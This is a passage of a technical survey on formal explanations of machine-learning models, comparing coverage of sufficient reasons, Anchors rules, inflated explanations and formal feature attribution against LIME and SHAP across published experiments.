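Researchers in formal explanation often cite a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller to justify limiting explanations to seven features, plus or minus two. That article concerns people's general capacity to process information, so it only indirectly supports a limit on explanations of machine-learning models.

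Experiments in which people used sets of if-then rules provide more direct evidence. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, found that almost every increase in complexity made people slower. Extra lines and new concepts had a much larger effect than repeated variables. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, found the same general pattern in six experiments. These results suggest that the number of features is an incomplete measure of difficulty, because one explanation can be harder to follow than another of the same length.

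The evidence on accuracy is less clear. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that longer rule sets led to slower responses, less accurate answers, and lower satisfaction. A later survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), summarizes the 2018 study of 100 participants but mentions only the effects on speed and satisfaction.

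An explanation that is easy to use can also make people too trusting. The 2025 survey describes an experiment with more than 1,500 participants in which people who saw an explanation for each of a model's recommendations were more likely to accept the recommendations, even wrong ones. The rule-set experiments varied the complexity of the rules but did not test whether people do better with a short rule that has exceptions or a longer one that has none.

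## Comparing how many inputs an explanation covers

Shorter explanations tend to apply to more inputs, which is one reason to prefer them, but the number of features is only a rough guide to how many inputs an explanation covers. Coverage measures this directly, as the share of inputs that satisfy the explanation. If all inputs are equally likely, an explanation that fixes one feature with ten possible values covers a tenth of them, while a longer one that fixes two yes/no features covers a quarter.

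When one explanation contains another, the smaller one covers at least as many inputs, because every input that satisfies the larger explanation also satisfies the smaller one.

### Which inputs to count

For a set of inputs X and an explanation that fixes the features in S at the values of the instance v,

coverage of S in X = |{ x in X : xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S }| / |X|.

X can be the whole input space, the inputs that satisfy the domain constraints, or the rows of a dataset. The choice can change the result greatly. The pit viper's sufficient reason that includes the tail fixes six yes/no features, so it covers 1/64 of the input space, or 1.6 per cent. If no animal can have both a backbone and six legs, 96 of the 128 combinations of the seven tested features remain, and the reason covers two of them, or 2.1 per cent. In the records of a reptile house with 95 pit vipers and five toads, it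 covers 95 per cent of the rows.

Anchors measures coverage over data and uses it only to choose among rules that already meet its precision threshold. Maximizing coverage alone would always return the rule with no conditions, because that rule covers every input.

### Coverage without precision is misleading

The Anchors rule for the pit viper has four yes/no conditions (no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins) and covers 1/16 of the input space. That is four times the coverage of the sufficient reason. But the model predicts "reptile" for only 3/32 of the inputs that the rule covers. The share of all inputs that the rule both covers and predicts correctly is therefore

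1/16 × 3/32 = 3/512,

compared with 1/64, or 8/512, for the sufficient reason. The model predicts "reptile" for 12/512 of all inputs, so the rule accounts for a quarter of them and the sufficient reason for two thirds. The conditions on hair and teeth do the damage. The model ignores both features, so each condition halves the coverage without improving the precision.

Multiplying coverage by precision doesn't give a reliable single score either. An empty rule that predicts "reptile" for every input would score 12/512, higher than the sufficient reason, although it is wrong for almost 98 per cent of inputs, so a comparison has to report both coverage and precision.

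### Using coverage to choose among sufficient reasons

Domain constraints can give a prediction many sufficient reasons, some of which add nothing to the others. Cooper and Amgoud call a reason superfluous if it names a feature that the model ignores, such as "pregnant" for a model that uses only a person's sex. They call a reason redundant if it names a feature that the model uses but applies only to inputs that another reason already explains. Suppose a model predicts 1 if a person is female or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "female" and "pregnant" are both sufficient reasons. Of the three possible kinds of people (men, pregnant women and women who are not pregnant), "female" covers both kinds of women and "pregnant" covers only one, so "pregnant" is redundant.

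Cooper and Amgoud's filter removes both kinds. It keeps a sufficient set only if no other sufficient set covers all the same possible inputs and more. They call the sets it keeps "coverage-based explanations". In their 11-feature example, the filter keeps only one of the 253 sufficient reasons, the single feature that the model uses.

The test compares the sets of inputs that sufficient reasons cover, not the sizes of those sets. If a model predicts "yes" when x₁ is 1 or when x₂ and x₃ are both 1, then for an input of three 1s, the reason x₁ = 1 covers half of the input space and the reason x₂ = x₃ = 1 covers a quarter. The test keeps both, because the second also covers inputs in which x₁ is 0. Without constraints, the test removes no sufficient reasons.

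Two further conditions shorten the list. A coverage-based explanation can contain an unnecessary feature if the constraints make that feature follow from the others, so a *minimal* coverage-based explanation is one that stops being a coverage-based explanation if any feature is dropped. Several minimal explanations may still cover exactly the same inputs. For example, a constraint might make "x₁ and x₂ are both 1" equivalent to "x₃ is 1". A *preferred* coverage-based explanation is one chosen to represent such a group. The definition does not specify which one to choose, so a program could keep the longer explanation.

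These refinements take a lot of computation. To show that a sufficient set is coverage-based, a reasoner has to find a counterexample to every rival set with greater coverage. This "for every rival, there exists a counterexample" structure puts the test in the harder class Π₂ᵖ. Cooper and Amgoud's search starts from any sufficient set, looks for a rival that covers more, switches to it and repeats. With n features, the search needs at most n of these tests, plus up to 2n ordinary SAT queries if the explanation must also be minimal.

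Checking only a sample of inputs takes less computation. For m sampled inputs and n features, finding a sufficient reason takes on the order of mn² steps, and finding any of the three coverage-based types takes m²n². For the adult dataset, with 5,579 distinct inputs and 12 features, that is roughly 800,000 and 4.5 billion steps, both of which are feasible.

However, explanations of different predictions can then contradict each other. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a model decides whether animals are mammals. The explanation for a mouse is that it gives milk, and the explanation for an eagle is that it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations assign it to different classes. Both explanations pass if the sample contains no such animal.

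The table summarises the guarantees that distinguish the types. "No dependent reasons" means that no explanation of a prediction is a special case of another.

| Type of explanation | No unnecessary features | No dependent reasons | No duplicates in coverage | No contradictions between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason under constraints | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Coverage-based | No | Yes | No | Yes |
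| Minimal coverage-based | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preferred coverage-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient reason from a sample | Yes | No | No | No |
| Coverage-based, from a sample | No | No | No | No |
| Minimal coverage-based, from a sample | Yes | No | No | No |
| Preferred coverage-based, from a sample | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Replacing single values with ranges

A sufficient reason normally fixes each of its features at one exact value, which limits its coverage when features have many values. If the yes/no feature is replaced with the Zoo dataset's six possible numbers of legs, the pit viper's sufficient reason has to fix the number of legs at zero, and it covers only 1/192 of the inputs. The Anchors rule covers and correctly predicts 5/512, nearly twice as many. But the model's prediction only requires the number of legs to differ from six. If the reason allows 0, 2,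 4, 5 or 8 legs, its coverage rises to 5/192, which is again more than the rule's.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) formalises this idea. An inflated explanation gives each feature i in a sufficient reason S a set of values Eᵢ that contains the original value vᵢ, such that

for every x in F: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c,

and no Eᵢ can grow without breaking the guarantee. For a numerical feature, Eᵢ is usually an interval.

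*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of disease for people who are at least 60 and weigh at least 80 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the sufficient reason consists of those two exact values. If ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg, both in whole numbers, this reason covers one of the 6,161 possible combinations. The inflated explanation, "aged 60 to 80 and weighing 80 to 150 kg", covers 1,491 of them, or 24 per cent.

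There are often several ways to inflate a reason, and they differ in coverage. Suppose a model has two features with whole-number values from 0 to 10 and predicts "yes" if their sum is at least 10. For the input (8, 8), widening the first feature's range as far as possible gives 2 to 10, which leaves only 8 to 10 for the second. These ranges cover 27 of the 121 possible inputs. Giving both features the range 5 to 10 covers 36. Neither explanation can be widened further, but the second is more general.

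### Finding the most general explanation

The 2025 paper computes the inflated explanation with the greatest coverage for random forests, in which many trees vote on the class, and for boosted trees. These models compare features only with fixed thresholds, so their output cannot change between adjacent thresholds. The program can therefore divide each feature's range at the thresholds and work with a finite number of intervals.

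It measures an explanation's coverage by multiplying the shares of the features' ranges that the explanation allows. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which an optimiser can handle:

log coverage = Σᵢ log( length of Eᵢ / length of the full range of feature i ).

Two solvers then take turns:

1. The first solver proposes the explanation with the greatest coverage that its constraints permit. At the start there are no constraints, so it proposes the whole input space.
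2. The second solver, which has the encoded model, looks for an input within the proposed ranges that receives a different prediction.
3. If it finds one, the program reduces this counterexample to a contrastive explanation and adds a constraint that makes every later proposal exclude it.
4. If it finds none, the proposal is the answer.

The solver tries larger proposals first and rejects each one that contains a counterexample, so the first proposal to pass must be the most general explanation.

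Izza and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a forest of three trees that classifies iris flowers. Its thresholds for petal width are 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65, on a range from 0 to 3. The flower to explain has a petal width of 0.2, so the explanation's upper limit on petal width can be 0.75, 1.55, 1.65 or 3. The model assigns a different class to a flower that differs only in having a petal width of 0.8. The program therefore requires petal width to stay below 0.75. This condition is sufficient because two of the three trees vote for "setosa" whenever petal width is below 0.75. The most general explanation has one condition and covers a quarter of the input space.

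The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features and thresholds, so the encoding of the first solver's task matters. The simplest encoding has a yes/no variable for every range a feature could take, and the number of ranges can grow with the square of the number of thresholds. A second encoding uses variables for the lower and upper limits of each range, which lets a single short clause exclude a counterexample. Both run on a MaxSAT solver. A third rewrites the second as an integer program for the commercial solver Gurobi.

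The researchers tested all three on random forests for 12 numerical datasets, with 25 inputs from each and a limit of 15 minutes per input. The first version ran out of time on 68 of the 300 inputs and the second on 34, while the integer program finished every one. The integer program's average time per dataset ranged from 0.14 seconds to a little over three minutes. An ordinary inflated explanation took less than a second to compute on average.

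The next table gives the average coverage, as a percentage of the input space.

| Dataset | Forest, ordinary inflated | Forest, most general | Boosted trees, ordinary inflated | Boosted trees, most general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann-thyroid | 2.6 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 17.8 |
| Appendicitis | 5.3 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 24.3 |
| Banknote | 11.8 | 24.1 | 18.2 | 21.3 |
| Breast cancer | 15.4 | 23.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Bupa | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
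| Car | 52.4 | 53.6 | 26.5 | 26.9 |
| Ecoli | 3.2 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Haberman | 6.5 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Iris | 9.7 | 9.9 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| Lupus | 19.9 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 19.5 |
| New-thyroid | 10.0 | 12.6 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Wine | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 14.0 |

For forests, the search at least doubled average coverage on six of the 12 datasets, and raised it more than tenfold on bupa, a dataset on liver disorders. It made almost no difference on car and iris. The gain for a single input can be far larger. For one bupa input, the most general explanation of the boosted trees' prediction covered about 98,000 times as much of the input space as the ordinary inflated explanation.

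The most general explanations cover more inputs without using fewer features. For forests on lupus, they had 1.8 features on average, while the ordinary ones had 1.4. An explanation that restricts two features slightly can cover more inputs than one that restricts a single feature severely.

These percentages are calculated from feature ranges, not real cases. An explanation may cover a quarter of the input space and still apply to hardly any real cases if most of that quarter consists of unusual combinations. Izza and colleagues also define a version based on the share of training rows in each interval, but it too multiplies across features. If two binary features always have the same value and each is 1 in half the rows, the formula gives a coverage of 1/4 for "both are 1", although half the rows satisfy it.

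### Anchors and sufficient reasons on the same data

Takemura and Inoue (2024) directly compared the coverage of Anchors rules and sufficient reasons in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*. Their main aim was to test their own heuristic method, which selects rules from the branches of the trees, but they also ran Anchors at its default threshold and computed sufficient reasons with PyXAI. They measured coverage and precision on held-out data, using 100 resampled rows in each of five rounds of cross-validation. The table gives the average coverage in per cent for the 13 datasets on which Anchors finished; it ran out of memory on a fourteenth.

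| Dataset | Decision tree, Anchors | Decision tree, sufficient reason | Random forest, Anchors | Random forest, sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 26 | 33 | 36 | 3 |
| Autism | 11 | 62 | 8 | 11 |
| Breast cancer | 38 | 45 | 28 | 9 |
| Cars | 21 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Compas | 10 | 34 | 12 | 2 |
| Credit, Australia | 51 | 51 | 22 | 9 |
| Credit, Germany | 27 | 31 | 7 | 1 |
| Credit, Taiwan | 52 | 61 | 61 | 4 |
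| Heart | 31 | 40 | 14 | 7 |
| Ionosphere | 4 | 44 | 3 | 4 |
| Kidney | 10 | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Kr-vs-kp | 17 | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| Voting | 50 | 48 | 42 | 19 |

For single decision trees, sufficient reasons offered a guarantee and also covered more rows than Anchors on nine of the 13 datasets, tied on two and covered fewer on two. Their coverage averaged 40 per cent across the datasets, compared with 27 per cent for Anchors. For random forests, Anchors covered more rows on 11 of the 13 datasets. Its coverage averaged 21 per cent across all 13, compared with 7 per cent for sufficient reasons.

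The guarantee reduces coverage more in a forest because a sufficient reason has to secure the vote of many trees, whatever values the free features take. On the Taiwanese credit data, the average sufficient reason had 43 conditions and the average Anchors rule had 1.6. Anchors' rules were at least 98 per cent precise on the held-out rows of every dataset, so someone who cares only about similar data loses much coverage by requiring a proof. The experiment did not test the rules' precision on the rest of the input space.

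A few of the forest results suggest that the encoding was imperfect. A sufficient reason should have a precision of exactly 1 on any data, but the average was 0.99 on the adult, cars and heart datasets. One possible cause is the voting rule. Izza and colleagues point out that forests in the widely used library scikit-learn add up weighted votes, whereas earlier encodings gave each tree one equal vote.

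For decision trees on the ionosphere data, which consist of 34 numerical radar measurements, Anchors' rules were shorter than the sufficient reasons, with 2.9 conditions against 3.3, but covered 4 per cent of the rows instead of 44. This is probably because PyXAI builds its reasons from the trees' own threshold tests, so they already describe ranges instead of exact values. Anchors needs numerical features divided into intervals beforehand, and a condition that selects one narrow interval excludes far more rows than "below this threshold" does.

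Anchors can also produce rules that cover few inputs when the model is complex. Takemura and Inoue tested it on boosted trees trained with LightGBM, which PyXAI did not support, and its average coverage was 5 per cent or less on 12 of the 13 datasets. On the adult dataset, its rules had 94 conditions on average and covered 1 per cent of the rows with a precision of 1.00. Takemura and Inoue's own rules had five conditions and covered 79 per cent with a precision of 0.87.

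This comparison did not use the most general sufficient reasons available. Izza and colleagues computed those but compared them only with ordinary inflated explanations, so neither experiment measures how much of Anchors' lead on random forests would remain against the most general ones.

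## Comparing importance scores with formal feature attribution

Set overlap is the simplest measure of whether an explanation names the same features as a sufficient reason, which precision, size and coverage do not show. It is the number of features the two share divided by the number that occur in either. For the pit viper, the Anchors rule and the sufficient reason that contains the tail share two features (milk and fins) of the eight that occur in either, so their overlap is 0.25.

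An explanation can have a high overlap with a sufficient reason and still be incorrect. The five features common to both of the pit viper's sufficient reasons have an overlap of 5/6 with each, but they do not guarantee the prediction. Together, the seven features that the model tests do guarantee it, and their overlap with each reason is only slightly higher, at 6/7. A missing feature and an unnecessary one lower the overlap in the same way, but only the missing one breaks the guarantee.

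The result also depends on which sufficient reason serves as the reference. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets all of these conditions, the sufficient reasons are age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. Suppose a tool returns "credit score". Its overlap is 1 if the researcher computed the same reason and 0 if the researcher computed either of the others. Averaged over all three reasons, the overlap is 1/3, although the explanation is correct. Comparing with the nearest reason gives 1, which is fairer, but the researcher must then search all the reasons. When there are thousands, even a poor explanation may resemble one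 by chance.

### Turning all the sufficient reasons into scores

Instead of turning LIME and SHAP scores into sets, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, turned the sufficient reasons into scores. Formal feature attribution (FFA) is the share of all sufficient reasons for a prediction that contain a given feature:

FFA(i) = (number of sufficient reasons containing i) / (number of sufficient reasons).

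For the pit viper, the five shared features score 1, tail and venomous score 1/2, and every other feature scores 0. A feature has a positive score exactly when it is relevant.

FFA counts a feature equally whether it belongs to a reason with two features or one with ten. Yu and colleagues therefore also define a weighted version, in which each sufficient reason divides one point equally among its features:

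WFFA(i) = (1/N) × Σ 1/|S|,

where the sum runs over the sufficient reasons S that contain i, and N is the number of all sufficient reasons. The pit viper's five shared features now score 1/6 each, and tail and venomous score 1/12 each. Weighted scores always add up to 1, whereas FFA scores add up to the average size of a sufficient reason, which is six here.

### Listing the reasons, and stopping early

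Computing FFA exactly requires every sufficient reason. Yu and colleagues list them with a version of MARCO, an algorithm for analysing contradictory constraints. It uses the hitting-set link between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations, and keeps a list of each:

1. Propose a minimal set of features that shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason found so far, and that is not already on the list of contrastive explanations.
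2. Ask the reasoner whether changing only those features can change the prediction.
3. If it can, add the proposed set to the contrastive explanations.
4. If it can't, the remaining features are sufficient. Reduce them with the deletion algorithm and add the result to the sufficient reasons.
5. Stop when there is nothing left to propose.

In the example, a boosted-tree model trained on a simplified adult dataset predicts an income below $50,000 for a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week. The algorithm first proposes changing no features. This cannot change the prediction, so the algorithm reduces the full set of features to a sufficient reason, perhaps education and hours. It might then propose changing education. With a doctorate, the man's total score would rise from −0.4073 to 0.0397 and the prediction would change, so education alone is a contrastive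 explanation. Changing only hours, the next proposal, cannot change the prediction, so the algorithm reduces the other features to a second sufficient reason, education and marital status. The last proposal, changing both hours and marital status, gives another contrastive explanation. Education has an FFA of 1 because it is in both sufficient reasons, while hours and marital status are in one each and have an FFA of 1/2.

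Each failed proposal yields a new sufficient reason, because the features that remain lack at least one member of every reason already found. Early proposals fail often because the algorithm has little information about which features matter, so it quickly collects a varied list of reasons.

The user can stop at any time and estimate the shares from the reasons found so far, all of which are proven. If the user stopped after one reason in the example, education and hours would both score 1 and marital status 0. A positive early score proves that a feature is relevant, but a zero may only mean that no reason containing the feature has been found yet. The reasons found are not a random sample, so the method gives no margin of error for the estimates. Yu and colleagues found that the estimates converged quickly in their experiments, but they leave open whether this happens in general.

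### Three measures of agreement

Yu and colleagues compared lists of scores in three ways. One measure, the error, is the sum of the absolute differences over all features, Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|. The other two depend only on the order of the features.

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of features and checks whether both lists put them in the same order. For d features without ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (d(d − 1)/2).

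It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 on average for unrelated ones.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top feature of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on. If A_k is the share of features that the two top-k groups have in common,

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(k−1) × A_k,

where p is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller p puts more weight on the top places. Compared with the order a, b, c, both b, a, c and a, c, b have a tau of 1/3, because each reverses one pair. RBO is higher for a, c, b, which has the right feature at the top. Unrelated lists do not have an RBO of 0, however. If every depth counts equally, two random orders of six features have an average overlap of 0.58.

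Two lists of scores can rank features in the same order even when the error between them is large. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1. For an input of three 1s, the sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, so the FFA scores are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. If all inputs are equally likely, the exact Shapley values are 11/24, 2/24 and 2/24. Both methods rank x₁ first and tie the other two.

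When each list is scaled to sum to one, FFA gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the Shapley values become 11/15, 2/15 and 2/15. The absolute differences total 7/15, or 7/11 if each list is instead scaled so that its largest score is 1. The Shapley values are exact, so the differences come from what each method measures. SHAP measures how much each feature moves the average output, and FFA measures how often a feature appears in a proof.

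### LIME and SHAP on tabular data

Yu and colleagues trained boosted trees (25 per class, of depth 3) on 80 per cent of the rows of 11 tabular datasets and explained every remaining row. Rows had an average of 1.4 to 33 sufficient reasons, depending on the dataset, and listing them all took less than two seconds on average. Yu and colleagues took the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores, scaled them to between 0 and 1, and compared them with the exact FFA.

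| Dataset (features) | Error, LIME | Error, SHAP | Tau, LIME | Tau, SHAP | RBO, LIME | RBO, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (12) | 4.48 | 4.47 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Appendicitis (7) | 2.25 | 2.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Australian (14) | 5.13 | 4.49 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Cars (8) | 1.53 | 1.40 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Compas (11) | 3.28 | 2.67 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
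| Heart-statlog (13) | 4.48 | 3.71 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Hungarian (13) | 4.56 | 4.14 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Lending (9) | 1.39 | 1.44 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Liver disorder (6) | 2.39 | 2.28 | −0.22 | −0.21 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Pima (8) | 2.72 | 3.00 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Recidivism (15) | 4.73 | 4.76 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

LIME's average errors range from 1.39 to 5.13 and SHAP's from 1.40 to 4.76. Because the error is a sum, it tends to grow with the number of features. LIME's error per feature is largest on liver disorder (0.40) rather than Australian (0.37).

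A useful baseline is a list that scores every feature zero. Its error equals the sum of the FFA scores, which is the average size of a sufficient reason. Yu and colleagues do not report those sizes, so the average from the 2019 experiment, which used larger models, serves as a rough estimate. On lending and adult, the errors of LIME and SHAP are about as large as this estimate, so the tools may be no closer to FFA than a list of zeros. On compas and recidivism, their errors are smaller than the estimate.

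The feature rankings agree little better. Tau lies between −0.39 and 0.27, and the values for LIME and SHAP are usually close to each other. Both have their lowest tau on lending, although their errors there are among the smallest. Ties may partly explain this. If only two of the nine lending features are relevant, the other seven tie at zero, so 21 of the 36 feature pairs are tied. In describing tau, Yu and colleagues do not say how they treated ties.

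The input space also affects the comparison. For one defendant in the compas data, FFA and LIME both rank "Asian" as the most important feature, while SHAP gives it very little weight. The data have a separate yes/no feature for each group, and this defendant is recorded as African American and not Asian. If the input space were constrained so that each person belongs to one recorded group, "African American" would imply "not Asian", and the FFA scores could change.

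Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with weighted FFA and obtained almost the same results, with errors ranging from 1.37 to 4.96 for LIME and from 1.36 to 4.67 for SHAP.

They also tested logistic regression models that predict whether a code change will introduce a bug, using 500 inputs from each of two open-source projects, Openstack and Qt. Computing exact FFA took less than a second per input because these models are monotone, meaning that raising a given feature's value always pushes the prediction in the same direction. Tau was between −0.13 and 0.05, so the disagreement also occurs in simple models.

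### Images and approximate scores

For images, the researchers used boosted trees that distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s, handwritten 1s from 7s, and X-rays showing pneumonia from normal ones. They explained the trees' predictions for 15 test images per task, at 10 × 10 and at 28 × 28 pixels, treating each pixel as a feature. The table also shows the FFA estimate after ten seconds.

| Images | Error, LIME | Error, SHAP | Error, FFA after 10 s | Tau, LIME | Tau, SHAP | Tau, FFA after 10 s |
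|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3, small | 11.50 | 10.07 | 5.74 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 1 or 7, small | 12.64 | 8.28 | 4.16 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Pneumonia, small | 17.32 | 17.90 | 5.37 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 1 or 3, large | 49.66 | 22.77 | 9.44 | −0.80 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 1 or 7, large | 55.10 | 24.92 | 11.78 | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Pneumonia, large | 62.94 | 31.55 | 8.17 | −0.66 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

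After ten seconds, approximate FFA was closer to the reference than LIME or SHAP on every task and measure. Its tau was often only slightly higher than SHAP's, for example 0.49 versus 0.48 on the small images of 1s and 3s, and SHAP took less than a second. After 20 minutes, approximate FFA's tau on the small images had risen to between 0.80 and 0.92.

For the small images, the reference scores are exact. Listing every sufficient reason took about two to four hours per image on average, and the average number of reasons ranged from 4,028 to 15,782. For the large images, the reference scores are the same algorithm's estimates after two hours. The ten-second list is the beginning of the two-hour list, so the scores from the two lists will agree to some extent, and both could be far from the exact scores.

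The results on large images also show that Yu and colleagues, who do not specify their scaling, did not make each method's scores sum to one for each image. If they had, the LIME and SHAP errors for an image could differ by at most 2, but the average errors on pneumonia differ by 31. Much of LIME's error may therefore come from moderate scores on many pixels, which add up over 784 features.

LIME's tau of −0.80 is harder to explain, since a tool with no information would score about 0. Without ties, it would mean that LIME puts 90% of pixel pairs in the opposite order from FFA. But even with 25 trees for each of the two classes, the model can test at most 350 of the 784 pixels, so at least 434 tie at an FFA of zero. The rule used to order those pixels could change tau a great deal.

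### A faster way to list the reasons

By proposing contrastive explanations, the algorithm quickly finds varied sufficient reasons, but it later spends most of its time on contrastive explanations that add nothing to the formal feature attribution. A version that proposes sufficient reasons directly gives worse early estimates but finds the complete list much faster. In *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2024), Yu, Farr and colleagues start with the original version and then switch to the second.

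The program looks at the last 50 explanations of each kind. It switches when the sufficient reasons are on average at least twice as large as the contrastive explanations, or when the size of a new contrastive explanation is within one feature of the recent average. Small contrastive explanations are a sign to switch because each failed proposal leaves a large set of features, and the deletion algorithm needs one query per feature. The program keeps everything it has found so far.

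The researchers tested the method on 75 inputs, 15 each from the three small-image tasks, a dataset of sarcastic headlines and a dataset of tweets about disasters. Computing the exact FFA took an average of 5.4 hours with the original version, 54 minutes with the version that proposes sufficient reasons from the start, and 58 minutes with the version that switches. According to the 2023 preprint, the original version had the smaller error only during roughly the first 4 per cent of the slowest version's running time. The switching version stayed close to whichever of the other two was better at the time, but its slowest case still took 8.6 hours.

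Contrastive explanations determine the sufficient reasons, but computing FFA from a list of them is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of counting problems. Yu, Farr and colleagues proved that this holds even if every contrastive explanation has just two features. In that case, one can draw the features as points and each contrastive explanation as a line between two points. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets of points that touch every line. With lines a–b and b–c, for example, they are {b} and {a, c}, so all three features have an FFA of 1/2. Counting such sets in a large graph is known to be hard, and a program that computed FFA from the lines could be used to count them with two calls.

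### Absolute or signed scores

The 2023 study took absolute values of the importance scores, so it treated a feature that counts strongly against the prediction as important support. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ is 1 or x₂ is 0, and both features are 1. The only sufficient reason is x₁, so the FFA scores are 1 and 0. If all inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are 3/8 and −1/8. Taking absolute values removes the sign that shows x₂ opposes the prediction, so x₂ looks like a supporting feature a third as important as x₁.

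*Evaluating the benefits of formal and heuristic explanations in machine learning*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, tested this choice and reports that signed LIME and SHAP scores work better than unsigned ones for finding sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. Some of the disagreement in the 2023 study may therefore come from the conversion rather than the tools, although any comparison with FFA has to handle negative scores somehow, because FFA has none. The thesis also found that sorting the features by their LIME scores before running the deletion algorithm reduced the average size of the sufficient reasons it returned, so LIME's scores contain useful information about sufficiency even when they differ from FFA.

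### Other ways to score the same reasons

In the loan example, each of the four features occurs in one of the three sufficient reasons, so FFA gives each a score of 1/3. Yet a credit score of 750 is enough by itself for approval, while the applicant's age helps only together with the purpose of the loan. The Aalto thesis concludes that both FFA and its weighted form give short reasons too little weight, and proposes a "lexicographic" version to correct this.

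Other alternatives come from power indices, which political scientists and economists use to measure voters' influence. Working independently of Yu and colleagues, Biradar and colleagues propose three scores. Apart from division by the number of reasons, the Holler–Packel index matches FFA and the Deegan–Packel index matches weighted FFA. The third, the responsibility index, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient reason that contains the feature. Another option is to keep the Shapley formula and set val(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient set and to 0 otherwise. For the loan, these definitions give the following scores.

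| Feature | FFA | Weighted FFA | Responsibility | Shapley value of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Purpose | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Credit score | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Bank balance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |

All four columns use the same proven reasons, but the credit score is as important as age, twice as important or five times as important, depending on the definition. A tool that ranked the credit score above age would therefore disagree with FFA and agree with the other three definitions.

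Biradar and colleagues use axioms to justify their three indices. All three give zero to a feature that occurs in no sufficient reason, and none depends on how the features are numbered. They prove that each index is the only one that satisfies a particular list of properties. For the Holler–Packel index, one of these properties is that a feature's score depends only on the reasons that contain it and never falls when it gains another. This holds for the raw count of reasons containing the feature, but not for FFA, which divides that count by the total number of reasons. If a feature is a sufficient reason by itself, its FFA is 1 when there are no other reasons and 1/3 when there are two others. The division doesn't change the order of features within one prediction, but it makes FFA scores harder to compare between predictions.

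Axioms do not single out one power index, because each index has its own list of them. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) notes that it is unclear which power indices suit measuring feature importance, or even which properties they should have. *The Explanation Game* (2025) objects that neither group's scores are based on Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) looks for a modified SHAP score that would link the two approaches.

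Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, point out that all these scores treat an insufficient set of features the same whether it excludes nearly all counterexamples or hardly any. In their example, a prediction depends on three features, and any two of them form a sufficient reason. FFA gives each feature a score of 2/3. The contrastive explanations are also the three pairs, but one counterexample changes only features 1 and 2, four change only features 1 and 3, and two change only features 2 and 3. Fixing feature 3 therefore excludes six of the seven counterexamples, fixing feature 1 excludes five, and fixing feature 2 excludes three. The Shapley version of their score, AxFi, divides the credit in the same 6:5:3 ratio. They show that AxFi takes polynomial time to compute for decision trees.

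### Models with a known answer

*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation tools, notes that the absolute quality of a list of scores usually can't be measured, because nobody knows the true scores. Biradar and colleagues ran a test in which the answer was largely known, using an attack that other researchers had designed to fool LIME and SHAP. The attacked model first checks whether an input looks like real data. If it does, the model's output depends only on race. If not, the output depends on one or two harmless invented features. LIME and SHAP sample many unrealistic inputs, so they mostly measure the harmless behaviour.

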